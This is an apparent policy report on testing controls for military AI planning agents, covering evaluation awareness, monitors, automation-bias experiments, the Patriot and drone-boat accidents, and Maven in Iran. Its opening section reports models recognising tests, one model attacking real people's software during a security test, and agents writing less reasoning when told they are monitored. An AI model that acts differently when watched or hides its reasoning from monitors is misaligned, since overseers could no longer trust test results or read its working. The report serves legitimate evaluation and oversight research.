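Suppose an agent completes 100 test runs without drafting a single forbidden order, but considers in 96 of them that it might be in a test. Only the other four runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and four clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 100 runs count and the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, but the test results can't show whether it does.

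A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tried to separate the two by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity. Recognition of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the model's automated audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent or less for three other recent Anthropic models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer does not know how far to discount a good result.

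A bad result loses much less of its value than a good one when the model suspects a simulation. In July 2026, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, attacked real people's software during an AISI security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

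If a model recognises a test, the effect on the results depends on which control is being tested. A simple filter that receives saved drafts will treat a planted order like a real one. Testers can test a monitor with an agent they have told to misbehave, as in AISI's sandbox experiment, so it doesn't matter much whether that agent recognises the test. But if the monitor is also a language model, it might recognise planted violations and score better than it would in service. Tests of trained refusals are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the model that recognises the test is also the control.

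Recognition can also leave a monitor with less reasoning to read. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor that relies on reading an agent's reasoning may therefore become less accurate when the supplier installs a newer model.

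#### How testers respond

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests more realistic in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They had one model simulate a situation step by step while the model under test criticised anything that looked artificial. They then showed the model under test a simulated transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time.

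| Model under test | Simulation chosen, ordinary method | Simulation chosen, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are real, but all four models could still usually pick out the test. The more realistic scenarios also drifted further from what the testers meant to examine, though they did reveal different failures. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests, but in the realistic versions it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. A headquarters should expect its real problems to look more like this hidden harm.

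Another approach is to replay real conversations. Before releasing a model, OpenAI can have it write the next reply in conversations that users had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the replays, the new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts.

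Its estimates of exact rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted that one form of cheating would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. This is a serious limitation for the planning agent, which does most of its work through other software. A headquarters buying its first agent would also have no earlier conversations to replay, although it could collect some during a trial period.

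Researchers have also tried to weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested by changing its internal activity during the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which this made a model behave more as it would in service. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not give a military tester. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. A buyer who receives that answer has no evidence either way about the model's behaviour and should not record it as a pass.

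## Experiments with human operators

An officer who has to approve each of the planning agent's orders is a control. Testers can score the officer as they would a monitor, by the share of bad plans rejected (the detection rate) and the share of sound plans rejected (the false alarm rate). Both rates depend on the person, the screen and the pace of work, so testers need experiments with people to measure them.

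Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies, lowers the detection rate. An officer might approve a bad plan because the agent recommended it, or miss a problem because no alarm went off. Under-trust, which researchers call algorithm aversion, raises the false alarm rate because the officer rejects good advice from a machine. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot in a DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

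Researchers first studied automation bias in older systems such as aircraft automation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites evidence of it in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A detection rate measured with one interface and crew may therefore not hold with a different interface or crew.

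### How much wrong advice people catch

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and judged from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The instructions described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right half the time under every description.

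Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so they changed their answers in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements, assuming that they almost never changed an answer that the advice supported. When the advice came from an AI, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones.

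Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice, at 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The last estimate is uncertain because only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, so these figures are not detection rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring detection. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The paper compares them with 702 participants in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong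 answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

However, the cadets missed more than 8.3 per cent of the AI's errors. Sometimes a cadet had already made the same mistake, and the wrong advice confirmed it. An officer who makes the same mistake as the agent will also approve the bad plan.

People did worse when they had to rely on memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, after which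 participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

These results give a rough detection rate. For every 100 disagreements in the laboratory, people changed 58 answers and ended up with 18 fewer right answers, so they must have changed about 38 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Of 100 wrong recommendations, about 72 would go to participants who had the right answer. Of those participants, 38 would switch to the wrong answer and 34 would catch the error. The other 28 errors would go undetected, because almost nobody changed an answer that the robot agreed with. The table shows the same calculation for all four groups.

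| Participants | Right before any advice | Still right after wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 77% | about 69% |
| Young civilians, aircraft | 52% | about 34% |
| University group, drone strikes | 72% | about 34% |
| Online group, drone strikes | 65% | about 20% |

The aircraft figures are probably a little too high, because the 77 and 52 per cent come from practice rounds without a time limit. Even without time pressure, the civilians did barely better than guessing, so much of their poor result may reflect difficulty with the task rather than trust in AI.

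Under-trust is harder to measure from these experiments. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But their 1,592 civilian trials roughly match the number of easier rounds in which civilians received any AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change. In the drone laboratory, by the same calculation as before, people rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them.

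None of the participants was a trained operator, and no mistake had real consequences. Holbrook and colleagues reminded their participants that errors could kill children, and the participants said they took the task seriously. The cadets earned very little course credit for completing the survey, however well they did.

The detection rate at an approval desk could be higher or lower than in the experiments. An officer would have maps and reports to check, which should help. But the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer normally sees the agent's plan first. In addition, half the advice in the experiments was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the agent could therefore make the officer worse at catching the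 errors that remain.

### Longer acquaintance and serving operators

People may still change their decisions on an adviser's recommendation after months of working with it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

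After advice from the robot, 49 per cent of cadets changed their first answer, compared with 48 per cent after advice from the human. This similarity suggests that people may defer to any familiar adviser, so replacing the agent with a human planner might not make the approving officer more careful. However, the experiment cannot give a detection rate because the dilemma had no correct answer. It also had no group that answered again without advice, so it cannot show how many cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

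The US Air Force has run trials with serving operators and much more realistic tasks. In a two-week event in summer 2025 called DASH 2, teams matched weapons to targets with and without AI tools. A Space Force general told The War Zone that the AI produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's options were not viable. For example, it might assign an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather. The general concluded that a human would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future".

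In a later event, DASH 3, US, Canadian and British operators worked with tools that generated whole battle plans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People working by hand took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The organisers watched for invented content, a known risk with language models, and said they saw none.

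These are good results for the planning tools, but the public accounts do not report how many of the unviable plans the operators caught. Henley reports that the operators' trust in the AI grew during the event. That trust may have been justified, but it would also have grown if the operators had stopped checking the plans.

### Seconds per recommendation

Suppose the planning agent sends an officer 60 plans an hour. A proper check of the route, the fuel and the commander's orders takes three minutes and finds 90 per cent of errors. The officer can check 20 plans an hour and has to approve the other 40 unread.

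| Plans per hour | Seconds for each | Share properly checked | Bad plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 100% | 90% |
| 60 | 60 | 33% | 30% |
| 120 | 30 | 17% | 15% |

The officer could skim every plan instead, but would then miss any error that takes more than a glance to find.

The US Army's goals imply a similar pace. The Maven Smart System is AI software that helps soldiers find and choose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope to use it to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, and that one corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to look at each target, each would have 36 seconds per target, and a single officer who approved every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

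None of the experiments measured how long people need to find an error in a plan. Participants in the aircraft task had 7 or 10 seconds to compare a few features of one picture, and many still answered incorrectly. The DASH 3 teams needed about 19 minutes to write plans. Checking a plan is faster than writing one, but even a tenth of that time would be 114 seconds, more than the 72 available.

The average pace may be more comfortable than the peak. GZERO Media (2026) reported that, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. At the higher rate, if 20 people were on duty around the clock and targets arrived evenly, one person could spend nearly six minutes on each target. But targets arrive unevenly, and Richard and colleagues point out that the agent's output, not the number of staff,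 determines how much each officer has to review, so officers have the least time when the fighting is most intense.

Some tools produce far more solutions than anyone could read. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two suppliers' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A single reader would have about 0.6 seconds for each solution. Software would have to choose a shortlist, and the officer would approve one option without seeing most of the alternatives. Testers would therefore need to check the shortlisting as well as the approval.

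### Training, displays and procedures

Findings from survey participants may not apply to military crews, who train for months, use displays designed for the job and rehearse what to do when something looks wrong. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend training, design and better processes as remedies for automation bias, based on case studies of cars, airliners and air defence (including the Patriot missile crews of 2003). They also warn that this bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

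The West Point results are the best evidence that training helps, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. But Kahn and colleagues could not show that training was the cause. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians and had much higher practice scores, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for those scores.

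The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for an adviser still in testing). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in service it would be if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, both advisers were right half the time, so the cadets gave more weight to a description that had no bearing on accuracy. A supplier's impressive test report could mislead an approving officer in the same way.

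Real operators may get little training. In early 2026 the U.S. Army was developing a standard eight-hour course on Maven because units were receiving the system so quickly. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people defer to it more, although they measured people's general background in AI rather than their practice with a particular tool.

Attempts to improve displays have had mixed results. Richard and colleagues found that showing operators more about how a system works tends to improve their performance, but some displays add to their workload. Explanations can increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer sound plausible. In remote supervision, the time available to step in is often a better predictor of how well operators take over than their experience is. Training probably can't make up for a pace that leaves operators no time to check.

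Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think for a while before they see the AI's advice. They cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and many still changed their answers to follow it.

An officer who works with one system for a long time could also pick up its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. An officer who has read the agent's plans for a year may come to see its usual mistakes as normal, and so miss the same problems it does.

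*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, is more optimistic. It argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because people can validate the AI's labels. This assumes that the human check works, which is the point in dispute. Trained crews may well do much better than the people in these experiments, but a buyer would need to see their detection rate at the pace they will actually work.

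### What a trial of approval must show

Testers can measure that rate by seeding errors, which means planting bad plans among the sound ones. Suppose ten officers each work a five-hour shift and review 60 plans an hour. Of the 3,000 plans, 60 contain a planted error, six for each officer. If the officers reject 42 of the 60, the detection rate is 70 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 57 to 80 per cent. The true range is somewhat wider, because an officer's tiredness can affect all six of their results, so those results are not independent.

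The buyer can use that detection rate to estimate how many bad plans the officer will approve. If 3 per cent of the agent's plans are bad, as with the best tool in DASH 3, the officer will receive nearly two bad plans an hour and approve roughly one every two hours.

The trial should run at the busiest pace the headquarters expects, and again at a slower one. If the officers catch 70 per cent of errors at 60 plans an hour but only 40 per cent at 120, the buyer can limit how fast the agent sends plans. Testers should also count the sound plans officers reject and the plans they approve too late.

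The choice of errors matters as much as the number. Officers see only plans that have passed the filter and the monitor, so the planted errors should be ones those layers miss. They should include mistakes the agent has made, and some that officers can find only by opening another document. Officers will know they are in a trial but should not know how many errors to expect.

Testers should also record what each officer opened before deciding. If an officer approved a convoy across a closed border without opening the map, the likely remedy is more time or a better screen. If the officer looked at the map and approved the plan anyway, the problem is more likely to be too much trust in the agent. Telling some officers that a colleague wrote the plans would help show whether that trust is specific to AI.

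Events like DASH would suit such a trial because they already bring together serving operators, realistic problems and experts who judge whether each plan is viable. The organisers would only need to plant some errors and publish the share that the operators caught. Officials who must decide whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" could also use that figure.

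## What accidents and field use have shown

In most of the experiments with human operators, participants knew that nobody would die if they followed bad advice. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system made similar decisions with live missiles, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Official inquiries into those losses show in detail how several controls can fail together. Press reports provide much more of the evidence for two later cases, a pair of drone-boat accidents in 2025 and the use of a language model to help choose targets in Iran in 2026.

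### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crews were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Patriot computer classified objects by flight path and other programmed criteria. One was whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.

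On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. An IFF query got no reply. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement, and the missile killed both airmen.

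Several controls could have broken this sequence:

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply (Mode 4) | The Tornado's IFF system had a fault, most likely a power failure |
| Cockpit warning | Some power failures did not trigger it, so the airmen did not know to use the procedure for a failed IFF |
| Unencrypted IFF reply (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and a descending Tornado fitted them |
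| Rules of engagement | They were not strict enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Crew judgement | Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic |

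The two IFF modes may not have been independent controls. The British inquiry concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But it found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. If the IFF system had lost all power, it could not have replied in either mode, and loading the codes would not have saved the aircraft.

The Tornado had also passed its test. Ground crew checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not log a fault. However, a check before engine start cannot detect a fault that develops later, and the lack of a logged fault does not prove that anybody received a reply. The senior commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover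 every kind of failure. The ministry said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. A press report from the time, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), mentions steps to install a new IFF system in all Tornados.

Human approval added little protection because the crew had almost the same information as the computer. They could see its classification and the failed IFF query that had contributed to it. The inquiry thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

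A separate investigation by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". CENTCOM officials attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF system, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. Repairing only the IFF system would have left the broad criteria and the crew's training unchanged.

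#### The other two incidents

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that on 25 March a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. A journalist with the battery described operators seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens, in a press account that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The public findings do not confirm that spurious tracks played a part.

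On 2 April, two Patriot batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. The object was a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier. The command centre ordered a battery to launch status, and the Patriots shot down the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CENTCOM's published summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

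Both batteries used the same kind of equipment, so if a shared flaw misled them, the second battery's matching report did very little to confirm the first.

#### What exercises had shown

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises before the war had revealed the same problem. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

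Exercises were much less likely to reveal the full combination of failures. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, an exercise with 500 sorties would have about a 2 per cent chance of including a shootdown. The wartime rate is imprecise, because two losses are consistent with true rates from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

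The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. A largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile engaged. With so few real threats, even a tiny false alarm rate could lead to the deaths of friendly aircrew.

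The board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The board wrote its public summary before the army could have made most of these changes, so the summary cannot show whether they worked. The laboratory evidence on automation bias also suggests that more operator control may not be enough by itself.

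### The 2025 drone-boat accidents

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbour in California during a US Navy test. The uncrewed vessel's engine started, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson attributed the start to "an inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Maritime Executive later wrote that a human participant had sent the command, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

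The second accident happened in July, during a Pentagon test designed to showcase its best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. According to The Maritime Executive, the moving boat appears in the footage to continue on its course after the impact.

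A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error combined to cause both accidents. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This account rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. But it is plausible, and testing a boat and its software separately could easily miss this kind of failure.

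Neither Reuters nor DefenseScoop reports that a stop or override function failed, or that anyone tried to use one. The accidents do suggest which controls needed testing. The obvious ones are a lockout that keeps the towed vessel's engine off until the tow line is clear and, for the collision, the moving boat's ability to detect an obstacle and turn or stop in time. As the stalled boat shows, a boat that stops in another's path is not safe, so testers should try shutdown commands with other boats moving nearby as well as on an empty stretch of water.

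The Navy held a safety stand-down after the capsizing and said it was adding safety procedures. Two people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris after the collision. L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, said it stood behind its product's safety. Reuters did not report that the software had caused either accident.

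The Navy office that buys these boats also came under review. The accidents were probably only part of the reason, since the Navy had already dismissed the office's leader after a complaint to its inspector general, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense had questioned whether some of the office's purchases were cost-effective. Buying continued, and in August the office began accepting proposals for larger uncrewed vessels that could carry out strikes. Public accounts of the response do not mention a new test that a boat's stop function must pass before the Navy accepts the boat.

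### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces used the Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built in. The Decoder described this as the US military's first large-scale use of generative AI to choose targets and plan strikes.

Published figures on the pace of targeting measure different things. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the same period, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

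If Maven suggested about 1,000 targets and US forces struck about 1,000, staff may have rejected almost none of the suggestions, or many of the targets struck may have come from lists that analysts had prepared before the war. The totals also don't show how often any individual officer rejected a suggestion. The pace of about one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent on each, because many people work in parallel and CENTCOM had reviewed targets before the campaign.

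Accounts of the model's role differ too. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. A buyer would need to know which description is right, because checking a finished target is a different job from following up a lead.

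Maven also recognises objects in images. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data published in 2024 showed it was about 60 per cent accurate at this task, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy was below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Those figures predate the Iran campaign by two years and do not measure how well officers catch the system's mistakes.

#### Human checks and the Minab strike

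Under US doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike each target and must distinguish military from civilian objects. An optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Public evidence of how well these checks worked in Iran comes mainly from one failure. On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*), although other tolls differ.

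US military investigators sent their findings on the strike to CENTCOM in April, an official told CNN in a story carried by KEYT. In May, CENTCOM's commander told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). AP (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had still not formally released any findings, more than 120 days after the strike. In September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

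Most of the detail therefore comes from journalists and unnamed officials:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces carried out the strike | UN mission's finding on reasonable grounds; preliminary US inquiry, known through the press |
| The strike was a war crime | UN mission's finding on reasonable grounds, which is not a court judgment |
| Outdated intelligence contributed to the mistake | Press reports citing US officials and other sources |
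| An analyst's warning never reached the target database | Press report on the investigation |
| AI did not cause the mistake | Unnamed officials and sources; no published evidence |

The most detailed account of the intelligence failure is a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site, which the US had listed as an Iranian naval facility, and flagged them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. It is unclear whether anyone began the optional vetting before the strike.

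Officials told The New York Times, whose story the Oman Observer carried, that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own unnamed sources. Both accounts may well be right, since the bad entry was years old. But whatever the cause, the human check that should catch bad recommendations from any source did not stop the strike.

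Speed may not have been the main problem either. Even with an hour, an officer could have checked the target against the database and found a match, because the database was wrong. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare old and new images to notice them. The Patriot crew had a similar problem because their screen showed little information that could contradict the computer.

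A trial of human approval should therefore include errors in the data as well as in the AI's output. Testers could change the listed use of a building in a copy of the target database, leave the correct information in another source, and count how many officers find it. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing the database with public services such as Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to review. This would be a useful extra check as long as the maps were not prone to the same mistakes as the database.

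### Whether failed controls get recorded

Accidents show where a control failed but not how often it worked. If Patriot computers had misclassified 100 friendly aircraft in 2003 and crews had held fire on 98 of them, human approval would have caught 98 per cent of the errors. If the computers had misclassified only four and crews had held fire on two, it would have caught 50 per cent. Two aircraft would have been lost in either case, and only a log of near misses could distinguish them.

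Public catalogues cannot supply that log because they collect cases the press has already reported. The AI Incident Database entry on the capsized support boat is based on a single news article. The OECD's entry on the drone-boat accidents, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), is AI-generated and attributes the capsizing to a software glitch, a cause the Navy had not confirmed.

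Official records can be more reliable, but they may be released slowly or kept secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified. CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18C, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. WOKV reported in June 2026 that senators had tried to speed up the release of the Minab findings with a clause in a defence bill that would withhold much of the Defense Secretary's travel money until Congress receives them.

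DoD may also have fewer people to produce such records. In a July letter published by Capitol Releases, senators wrote that the Defense Secretary had cut civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands by more than 90 per cent. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that DoD has halved the staff of DOT&E, its operational test office.

The public record of these cases does not settle whether DoD staff have a general duty to report a failed AI control. The Navy investigated the capsizing and CENTCOM investigated the school strike, but both inquiries followed visible harm, so they do not show what would happen if the planning agent's monitor missed an unlawful order and the approving officer caught it. The Brennan Center wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose known failures of the AI systems it buys, and some bills would require incident reports. Until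 a buyer knows that an existing duty covers such near misses, it can use the contract to require reports of them that record which control failed, which software version was running, what the operator saw and how many actions the system had taken since the last failure.

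## What audits and surveys found

Auditors can examine systems whether or not they have failed, whereas accident inquiries begin after someone notices a failure. Between November 2024 and October 2026, US government auditors published five reports on how DoD governs, buys or tests AI and weapons, and a think tank published a study of AI testing. Most found that DoD had too few experts or brought in its testers too late. None was designed to determine whether anyone had tested the controls on a particular system, or what the results were.

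### Ten AI projects

GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026, came closest. The auditors asked one official in each of ten parts of DoD about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists five armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command among the ten. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

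Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said they had not. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with DoD's six Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring.

The six teams that had identified risks may well have the safer projects. Almost any AI system carries some risk in military use, so a team that has identified none either has a very harmless project or has not looked hard enough.

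The answers about requirements are more worrying, because testers judge a system against its requirements. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the four answers mean that no requirement matched the tenets. If so, the testers on those projects probably had no standard for judging a monitor or a shutdown command. However, the officials had not broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. She also said some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three officials did not know about monitoring.

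The seven answers in which officials promised monitoring are weaker evidence than they seem, because one official might mean a monthly accuracy check and another a program that can stop the system within a second. Neither answer includes a detection rate.

EconoTimes reports that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Bot Mutiny reports two written comments on practical obstacles for testers: the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force found that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

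#### What ten answers can support

GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across DoD. By the Wilson formula, three "don't know" answers in a random sample of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent, or roughly 40 to 230 of the 378 AI projects DoD had counted. The auditors did not choose the cases at random, so the actual uncertainty is greater.

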